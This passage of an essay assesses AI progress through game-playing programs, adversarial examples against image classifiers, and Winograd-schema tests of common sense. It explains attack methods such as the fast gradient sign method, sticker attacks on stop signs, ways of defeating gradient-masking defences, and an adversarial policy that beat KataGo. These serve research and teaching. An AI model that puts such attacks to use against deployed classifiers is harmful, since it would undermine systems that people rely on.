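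On 13 April 2019, after the cut-off, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation. By then the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota, compared with 10,000 before the August losses, and it won 99.9% of games against the August version. The program had also been enlarged and adjusted many times, so the effect of computing power can't be isolated, but the improvement did not require the new planning methods. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the total training computation at about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of running at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

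OG had played a reduced game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without several items. When OpenAI trained the program with 25 heroes, its play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players in the weeks available. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

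StarCraft II players build up an economy and command an army, and must scout to see what their opponent is doing. Like OpenAI Five, DeepMind's AlphaStar played without tree search, but it began by imitating human games. It then trained in a league of agents, some of which were meant to find weaknesses in the others. bit-tech dates its 5–0 wins over the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz to December 2018, but DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) first revealed them on 24 January 2019, so the 2018 observer could not have known about them.

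AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, which people cannot, and it could issue very rapid bursts of precise commands in battle. DeepMind's researchers credited its decisions rather than its speed, but it is hard to compare with human players, as *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, from AI Impacts, explains. MaNa won a later live game against a version that had to move its view around the map. HEXUS relayed a report that this version had trained for the equivalent of 20 years instead of 200, so the loss could be due to the restricted view, the shorter training, or both. By October 2019 DeepMind had a version that played the full game at Grandmaster level, the top league, under conditions that professional players had approved.

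| Program | Opponent and date | Result | Limits on the game | Practice or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | none | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs during play |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | none | 48 TPUs during play |
| AlphaGo Zero | Lee Sedol's opponent, published October 2017 | 100–0 | none | 4.9 million games in 3 days |
| AlphaZero | Stockfish, published December 2018 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | none | about 9 hours of training |
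| OpenAI Five | two professional teams, August 2018 | 0–2 | 18 heroes | about 10,000 years of play |
| OpenAI Five | OG, April 2019 | 2–0 | 17 heroes, some items removed | about 45,000 years of play |
| AlphaStar | TLO and MaNa, December 2018 | 5–0 each | one map, one of three races | up to 200 years of play per agent |
| AlphaStar | ranked online players, 2019 | Grandmaster level | none | 44 days of training |

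### Convenient games or a general method?

In May 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed what made Go convenient for a learning program. Nothing is random or hidden. The possible moves are distinct, games are short and the result is clear. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and replay it millions of times, and there is a huge record of human play. A robot picking objects out of a bin has almost none of these advantages. On this sceptical view, AlphaGo showed how much a program could achieve with unlimited practice at a game like Go, but little about whether programs could do people's jobs.

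A sceptic could predict from this that AI would master more games, but that skill at one task would not carry over to a changed version of it, and that progress would stay slow wherever practice was hard to get. By the end of 2018 the record on transfer supported the sceptic. DeepMind conceded in its announcement of the final AlphaZero results that such systems often failed on "even slightly modified tasks".

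A more optimistic observer would have stressed that simple methods kept working on harder games as researchers used more computing power. This suggested that scale would often overcome the obstacles people named in advance. In particular, more training should be able to reverse OpenAI Five's defeats without a fundamentally new algorithm. Eight months later, more training had reversed them, at least in the reduced version of the game.

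Karpathy's list is a useful check on both views because later programs succeeded without some of the conditions on it. AlphaGo Zero did not need human games. Dota 2 had hidden information, an element of chance and more than a hundred times as many decisions per match as Go, and by August 2018 a program could give professionals a close game. The remaining conditions all made practice easy: a simulator, a clear score and as many attempts as the developers could pay for.

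An observer at the end of 2018 therefore had good reason to doubt that hidden information and long-range planning required new ideas. But the amount of practice needed was still a concern, having grown from hours of play on Atari to thousands of years on Dota. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that this much practice could be impractical outside a simulator. It also offered a partial solution, having used the same training system to teach a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a block around in its fingers.

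Better performance can also come from more computation rather than better methods. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher, told the forecaster Miles Brundage that record scores from very large runs partly reflected the resources available to researchers. That is a fair objection to treating each victory as a scientific advance. It matters less for predicting what AI will be able to do, because a system has the same capability whether it came from better methods or more hardware.

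### Forecasts made beforehand

Go programs beat top human players much earlier than expected. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Silver and colleagues likewise wrote that people had thought a win over any professional was "at least a decade away". These were rough estimates, and Bostrom's was based on the progress of programs that didn't use deep learning, most of them built by small teams. Still, the early win was some evidence that a new, well-funded method could outpace a steady trend.

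StarCraft is a better test, because people made their forecasts after AlphaGo. In January 2017 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He said a win would surprise him less than it would some people, but he also thought it plausible that the game needed big, longer-term breakthroughs. Later that year, WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* said that winning would take "numerous breakthroughs". The annual tournament for StarCraft programs gave little sign of the coming victory. In 2017 none of the top three entries used deep learning, though the fourth did.

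AlphaStar's December matches fell just inside Brundage's deadline, though they were played on one map and AlphaStar had some superhuman advantages. A single forecast at 50% reveals almost nothing about a forecaster's skill, so his other predictions are more informative. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) assessed eleven that had come due and found that four had failed, all because he had expected too much progress, though he pointed out that several of the forecasts could only have erred in that direction. For example, he had given 70% to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017. He calculated his Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, as 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% to everything. His predictions based on trends in Atari scores did better than those based on expert enthusiasm.

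In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds that a program would match the best StarCraft II players within about six years, and that a program with no more practice than the best Go players would beat them within about eighteen. The respondents evidently saw skill and efficient learning as separate problems. AlphaStar did not clearly arrive ahead of the StarCraft forecast, since it never defeated the best players in a formal match. The Metaculus question *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019) closed in November 2023 without such a win. DeepMind had moved on to other projects, so the lack of a win may reflect low interest more than the difficulty of the task.

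The victory at Go was a surprise. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II victories were less surprising to people who had taken Go into account, and one optimist who wrote down his forecasts expected more progress in the following year than occurred. It is hard to conclude from this record that forecasters in general had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, though it did give them reason to widen the ranges in their forecasts.

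### MuZero and the exploitable Go programs

In November 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind partly dealt with another item on Karpathy's list with a program called MuZero. It kept AlphaZero's search but looked ahead using learned predictions instead of the game's rules. From an internal summary of a position, it predicted what reward an action would bring and what the next summary would be. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set a record on Atari, but it still needed a great deal of practice in the real game. EfficientZero, which later learned Atari games from very little play, was a modified MuZero.

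In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program in the style of AlphaGo Zero and far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. Its main tactic was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the method to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

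KataGo had trained on positions that arise when strong programs play each other, and this strategy hardly ever comes up there. Searching further ahead reduced its losses but did not remove the flaw. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated training against attackers and a different kind of network, and newly trained attackers beat them all. The human teams that trapped OpenAI Five in 2018 had found a similar weakness through their own play. "Superhuman" in these games meant better than people at positions like those in training. The programs beat every opponent who played normally, but the sceptics had been right to doubt that they had a sound grasp of the game.

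### Search and self-generated experience outside games

This approach spread furthest in areas where a computer could check the results. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game that rewarded using fewer multiplications. For 4-by-4 matrices, in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, it found a method that took 47 multiplications, down from 49 for the best method then known. In July 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's style of training. It learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which software can verify every step of a proof. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and a separate geometry program solved a fourth, which together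 met the silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

Mathematics had a clear score and allowed attempts that needed only computing time, the two conveniences that remained on Karpathy's list after Dota 2, though it had no human opponent to imitate and no fixed board. Some programming tasks have the same conveniences, because a computer can run the code and test it. Physical work and most work whose quality is a matter of judgement lack them, or provide them only with more effort.

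Learning from self-generated attempts carried over to language models better than tree search did. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from their own answers, as AlphaGo Zero had learned from its own games. DeepSeek also tried adding a tree search like AlphaGo's, but left it out because text allows far more continuations than a Go board and the company could not train a value network good enough to guide the search.

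## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

By 2018 the best image classifiers beat people on ImageNet by some measures, but they also made mistakes that no person would. Changing each pixel of a correctly classified photograph too slightly for the eye to notice could make a network give a confident wrong answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. One short calculation can be enough to fool an image classifier, whereas fooling the superhuman Go programs took a specially trained opponent.

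### How tiny changes add up

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

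x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and x̃ is the altered one. The correct label is y, the network's weights are θ, and J is the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one number per pixel, the rate at which the error rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, +1 or −1, and ε is the amount by which every pixel's value changes.

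Imagine a single-layer classifier that multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A photograph of a cat scores +5. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10, to −5, so the classifier outputs "dog".

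Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.1. In general, the attacker can move the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so the possible change grows with the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in this nearly linear way, which also makes them easy to train. They tried the method on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. A change of about one brightness step per pixel made a leading ImageNet network label a panda as a gibbon.

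### Attacks and defences to the end of 2018

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had first reported such images for deep networks a year earlier. It used a slower search for the smallest change that would fool a network, and the search succeeded on every network studied. The network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest classified all the paper's published examples as ostriches. On handwritten digits, the targeted changes cut accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different examples, so the problem was not limited to one training run.

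Attacks soon became more practical. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) presented a single faint pattern that changed a classifier's answer on most photographs it was added to. Other researchers showed that attacks could work in the physical world. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and many still fooled the classifier. The following year Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that made a road-sign classifier label it a speed limit sign.

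The main defence was adversarial training, which means training the network on altered images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change that moves no pixel further than ε. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to do well despite it. To approximate the inner part, Mądry and colleagues took several small fast-gradient steps and pulled any pixel that had moved too far back within the limit. A network trained on the changes from a single large step learned to cope with those and still failed against the repeated steps.

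Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The network classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly and 87.3% of unaltered ones. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the protection lowered accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. Larger networks were more robust, while very small ones gave the same answer for every image. The researchers called the result "still far from satisfactory" but hoped that robust networks "may be within current reach".

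Most other defences did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence might pass the image through a filter that has no useful gradient. The standard attack, which follows the gradient, then fails, although images that would fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the filter did nothing, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' defence held, with an accuracy of 47%.

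Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a defender has to show that no method of attack works, because an attacker needs only one. At the end of 2018, after five years of work, the best-tested defence still failed on more than half of the attacked images in a ten-category test.

### Texture instead of shape

Classifiers also differed from people on images that weren't designed to fool them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each image to people for 0.3 seconds and also gave it to four standard networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three ranged from 17% to 43%.

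The training task seems to have been largely responsible, because networks could do well on it using textures, without learning much about shapes. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which removed the useful textures, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. The network now classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time and was more robust to most kinds of image distortion, including ones absent from its training data. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one raised it slightly above the original level.

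### Did the errors point to a long wait?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the early results that classifiers were "not learning the true underlying concepts" and compared them to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. A pessimist could argue from this that AGI needs real concepts, that these networks don't have them, and that years of attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed, so AGI must wait for a different kind of system.

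But a network can have learned something real about pandas and still be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it "somewhat misguided" to blame deep networks in particular, since simple linear classifiers had the same flaw and deep networks could at least represent functions that resist attack. Altered images could also fool networks trained on different examples, which suggested that the networks had learned some of the same patterns from the data. In early 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images designed to fool networks also misled people who saw them only briefly. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) says the errors may be a sign that networks and people learn in fundamentally different ways, but adds that this "should not discourage" hopes for the field.

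General capability also probably doesn't require this kind of robustness. The most damaging changes almost never occur by chance, so someone has to search for them. A network that correctly classifies 95% of ordinary photographs and 0% of attacked ones is still useful for sorting a photo library. In much intellectual work, too, nobody is tampering with the inputs. Detecting fraud and defending a computer network are exceptions, and an AI that failed at all such work would fall short of AGI as defined here. For most other jobs, the weakness limits where people can safely use a system more than it limits what the system can do.

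The texture results are less dramatic but better evidence for long AGI timelines. Even without an attacker, real work keeps presenting unfamiliar conditions, and a system that relies on the wrong cues will fail in some of them. Yet the study that documented the texture bias also greatly reduced it by changing the training images, without changing the network's design.

A careful observer in 2018 could therefore predict with some confidence that attackers would still be fooling image classifiers years later. To conclude that AGI was far off, the observer also had to assume that AGI required solving this problem first, and there was little evidence for that.

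### Two results from 2019

Two studies published after the cut-off added evidence to both sides of this argument. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images from the same website and a similar upload period as the originals, and had online workers check them in the same way. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best network dropping from 83% to 72%. That network's top-five accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. On a new version of CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

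The newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new test, and the ranking hardly changed. If the drop had come from years of tuning networks to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder, since they could recover almost exactly the old scores by using only the easiest ones. Claims of human-level vision had therefore depended on small details of how people chose the test images, but the progress researchers had measured on the old test was real.

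As an alternative to the Potemkin village explanation, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely partly on patterns that do predict the label but are fragile and meaningless to people. To test this, they altered a picture of, say, a dog until a network classified it as a cat, relabelled it "cat", and trained a new network only on such pictures. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the new network learned to recognise many unaltered images, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about cats. On this account, an adversarial example exploits something the network has correctly learned, and removing the weakness means preventing the network from using some of the patterns that predict the label.

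Researchers still disagree about how much this explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns and are blind spots in one set of weights.

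### Attacked accuracy since 2018

Progress on attacked images has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 networks on the field's main leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 network there used a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) and correctly classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered ones. The best ordinary network reached 99.5% on unaltered images. The leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024, which may reflect researchers' loss of interest as well as the difficulty of the problem.

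In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether scale alone could make image classifiers as robust as people. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted curves to the results. On these curves, accuracy on adversarial images rose slowly with computing power and levelled off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

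Human accuracy was also only about 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that people saw the wrong object or none at all. That estimate is rough, because it comes from three members of the research team who looked only at the images that had fooled the network, and it assumes that people would get all the others right.

| CIFAR-10, pixels moved by up to 8 of 255 steps | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
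|---|---|---|
| Typical network with ordinary training | about 95% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| People, estimated in 2024 | not given | about 90% |

The two 2024 networks faced a tougher set of attacks than the 2017 one, but this usually changes the score by only about a point. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading robust networks on ImageNet, where the usual test allows changes to the image half as large. The best network scored 62.3% under attack.

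Robust networks still don't classify images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, partly because one network in each pair had to match the person's choice. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

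*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently calls "cat" vary along about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space that almost any picture is close to one of them. The paper reports the same pattern in CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge number of captioned images, so broad pretraining had not removed the problem. More robust networks had categories with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust were still far above the 10 to 20 of real photographs.

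Scale helped much more with the weaknesses that appear without an attacker. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reported a network that scored about 84% on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test, slightly higher than the best 2018 network's score on the original test. A year later Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained a network with 22 billion weights that chose shape over texture 87% of the time. Language models also remain vulnerable to hostile inputs, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite doubts that anyone can make such large models robust at all. AI systems became far more capable in these years even though nobody had solved the problem of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013.

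## Tests of common sense in language

Image classifiers could score well by relying on texture instead of shape. Critics suspected that language programs had a similar weakness and lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that this fact helps people follow a story about packing, plan how to load a container and program a robot to do the loading. A system without such knowledge would presumably fail at most jobs. Deep learning also seemed badly placed to acquire it, because many of its successes had depended on large sets of labelled examples, and nobody had a labelled set of everything that people take for granted.

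### How a Winograd schema works

The best-known test of common sense was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and a second version with "advocated" in place of "feared".

"They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Grammar does not settle this, because the sentences have the same structure and "they" could refer to either group. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer both times, so it gets one wrong. A reader seems to need some knowledge of people and politics, such as that officials who fear violence may refuse a permit to a group that advocates it.

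Levesque's rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve from the words alone. In one rejected pair, some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so working out what "they" means takes no reasoning about the situation. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, so a program could guess the answer by counting words.

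The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing or following any rule that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences scores 50% on average. People get about 92% right.

### The 2016 contest

In July 2016 the challenge's organisers held a contest with a prize of $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% and came close to human performance. The first round used 60 pronoun problems because they were easier to collect than true Winograd schemas. Most came from published fiction and non-fiction. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". The program has to work out that "it" refers to the wart, rather than the donkey or the leg.

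Six programs from four teams took part, and the best answered 48.3% of the problems correctly, according to *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected some programs, and two of them reached 58.3% on corrected files, the score people usually quote. One of the organisers told IEEE Spectrum that random guessing would have scored 44%. People scored above 90%. No program qualified for the second round, so none attempted the actual Winograd schemas, and the contest was never held again.

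The result supported the view that machines were very far from common sense, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. Two of the four entrants were independent researchers, and no large company took part. One team entered three deep learning programs, two of which scored 58.3%. Kocijan and colleagues write that the other teams mostly entered programs containing only the knowledge needed for the published examples. Those teams' failure is therefore weak evidence about deep learning.

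### Shortcuts in reading tests

On other language tests, deep learning systems already scored close to humans. The most popular test was SQuAD, in which a program reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. By mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, if the question is which city hosted a congress in 1998 and the answer is Lyon, the added sentence might be "Turin hosted a festival in 1999." A careful reader ignores it, but a program that looks for the sentence most similar to the question may answer "Turin". The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%.

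A different shortcut turned up in tests of inference, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build the datasets, researchers gave premises to paid online workers and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The worker contradicted it by writing that she was not taking money for her sticks, and wrote the neutral hypothesis by adding a motive, that she was selling them to help provide for her family.

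Many workers used the same tricks, so words such as "not" gave the label away. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It chose the right label for about 67% of one large dataset and 53% of another, where guessing would score about a third. The classifier could not infer anything without the premise, so part of every published score on these datasets could have come from such clues in the wording.

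Both studies showed that programs understood text less well than their test scores suggested. But the programs relied on shortcuts that worked on the training data, much as texture did on ImageNet, so neither study showed that deep learning could do no better.

### The case for starting with more knowledge

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and his colleagues compared DQN with human players of Frostbite. They argued that people learn quickly because they start with knowledge that deep learning systems lacked. Infants already have a simple "intuitive physics", so they can keep track of objects and expect them not to move in impossible ways. They also have an "intuitive psychology", in which other people have goals and beliefs. Both help with new tasks, so a child with a new toy doesn't have to relearn that solid things hold each other up.

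The third ingredient was building causal models. On this view, people learn by working out the causes of what they see, whereas most neural networks of the time learned to recognise patterns. Someone with a causal model of a game can imagine what would happen if the rules or the goal changed. Lake and his colleagues proposed combining neural networks with structured models of this kind rather than abandoning them.

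This was probably the best-developed scientific argument that deep learning lacked something important. It drew on decades of research with children and was consistent with Dubey and colleagues' finding that people play much worse when a game hides familiar cues. But it was mainly an argument about how people learn. The developmental evidence could not show whether researchers would have to design each ingredient themselves or whether a network could learn them from data, such as text. AGI could easily take decades in the first case, but the wait might be much shorter in the second.

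### A language model on Winograd schemas in 2018

In June 2018, Trinh and Le of Google Brain reported early evidence for the second possibility in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. They used language models trained only to predict ordinary text, with no labelled Winograd questions or database of facts.

Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The method replaces "it" with each candidate in turn and asks the model how likely the rest of the sentence is:

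P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase)

The candidate with the higher probability is the answer. Trinh and Le mostly scored only the words after the pronoun, because "trophy" is a rare word and makes any sentence containing it look unlikely. They could also see which word had decided the matter by calculating a ratio for each later word wₜ:

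qₜ = P(wₜ | earlier words, with the right candidate) / P(wₜ | earlier words, with the wrong candidate)

If the model gives "big" a probability of 2% in the trophy version and 1% in the suitcase version, the ratio for that word is 2. The program answers correctly when the product of all the ratios is above 1. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, the word that differs between the paired sentences had one of the two highest ratios. This suggests the models were often responding to the right word.

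Trinh and Le combined 14 models to answer 63.7% of the standard set of 273 Winograd questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the previous system they cited. A combination of five models scored 70% on the 60 problems from the 2016 contest. Some of the improvement came from training text that they had selected because it shared words and phrases with the test questions, though not the answers. Without that text, a combination of ten models still scored 61.5% on the 273 questions.

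The result was public, came from a leading laboratory and included code, so an observer who followed language research could have found it, and specialists did. In October 2018, Saba replied in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that the work had three serious flaws and that data-based methods could not be taken seriously as models of common sense.

In November 2018, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues took a more measured view in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. They asked whether rising scores on Winograd schemas and a newer test, SWAG, reflected real progress. The Winograd set was so small, they pointed out, that the best of ten programs guessing at random would score above 55% more than a third of the time. They also found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and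 the owner has to get "it" repaired, which a program can solve because "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees.

Neither point explains the whole result. The chance that the best of ten guessing programs would reach 63.7% is less than one in 10,000. A program that solved all 37 easy questions and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so the associations could account for at most about half of the gain over guessing.

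Even so, a sceptic in 2018 would have been hard to persuade. The score was only about a third of the way from guessing to human performance. BERT, a stronger language model that Google released in October, did no better on a Winograd-based test than always giving the most common answer. Researchers later found that this was partly because the test presented the schemas as inference problems. An observer could reasonably have doubted that language models would master the schemas soon. But it was harder to justify claiming that text prediction could not produce anything like common sense, since a model had now made progress on a test designed to defeat word statistics.

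### From 64% to 90% in under two years

Scores then rose quickly. Kocijan and colleagues collected the results on the same 273 questions:

| Date | System | Extra training on pronoun problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 models | no | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT | yes | 90.1% |
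| May 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88.3% |

GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from OpenAI, used broadly the same method as Trinh and Le, with much larger models and more text. By 2020, the method had come close to human performance without any built-in knowledge of physics or psychology, though it had looked like a curiosity in 2018.

RoBERTa's extra training used WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems in the same style. Its makers had tried to keep the test hard by filtering out problems that a model could solve from patterns in the wording. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered version, but by 2021 another model had reached 91.3%, compared with 94% for people. Many of the new problems were poor. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man with anxiety and another with bipolar disorder, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves.

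### What the test had measured

By 2022 several of the challenge's creators had concluded that it did not measure common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, wrote that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but that a program could pass it without being able to reason sensibly in general. They said they had been wrong to assume that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well.

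They held this view for several reasons. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the correct explanation. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that scores fell considerably under stricter conditions, including controls for leftover word associations and for what models had learned from extra training. The questions also covered only a small part of everyday knowledge. Almost none concerned what one person believes about another's beliefs, for example.

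Some people predicted from the start that machines would pass the test without understanding language, so the criticism was not just a case of moving the goalposts. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The test's designers, however, changed their minds only after machines passed, although Levesque had presented it as a better alternative to the Turing test. Elazar's criticisms also apply mainly to models with extra training on the task, and less to GPT-3, which scored almost as well without it.

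If a machine can pass the test without common sense, as the test's creators concluded, then the failures of 2016 were poor evidence of how far away common sense was. If passing did require some common sense, machines acquired that much within four years. Either way, the low scores of 2016 gave little support for expecting a wait of several decades.

The shortcuts persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested inference datasets written by language models instead of paid workers. Classifiers again did well without seeing the premise, so the model-written hypotheses also contained clues to the correct labels.

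### Everyday questions in 2025 and 2026

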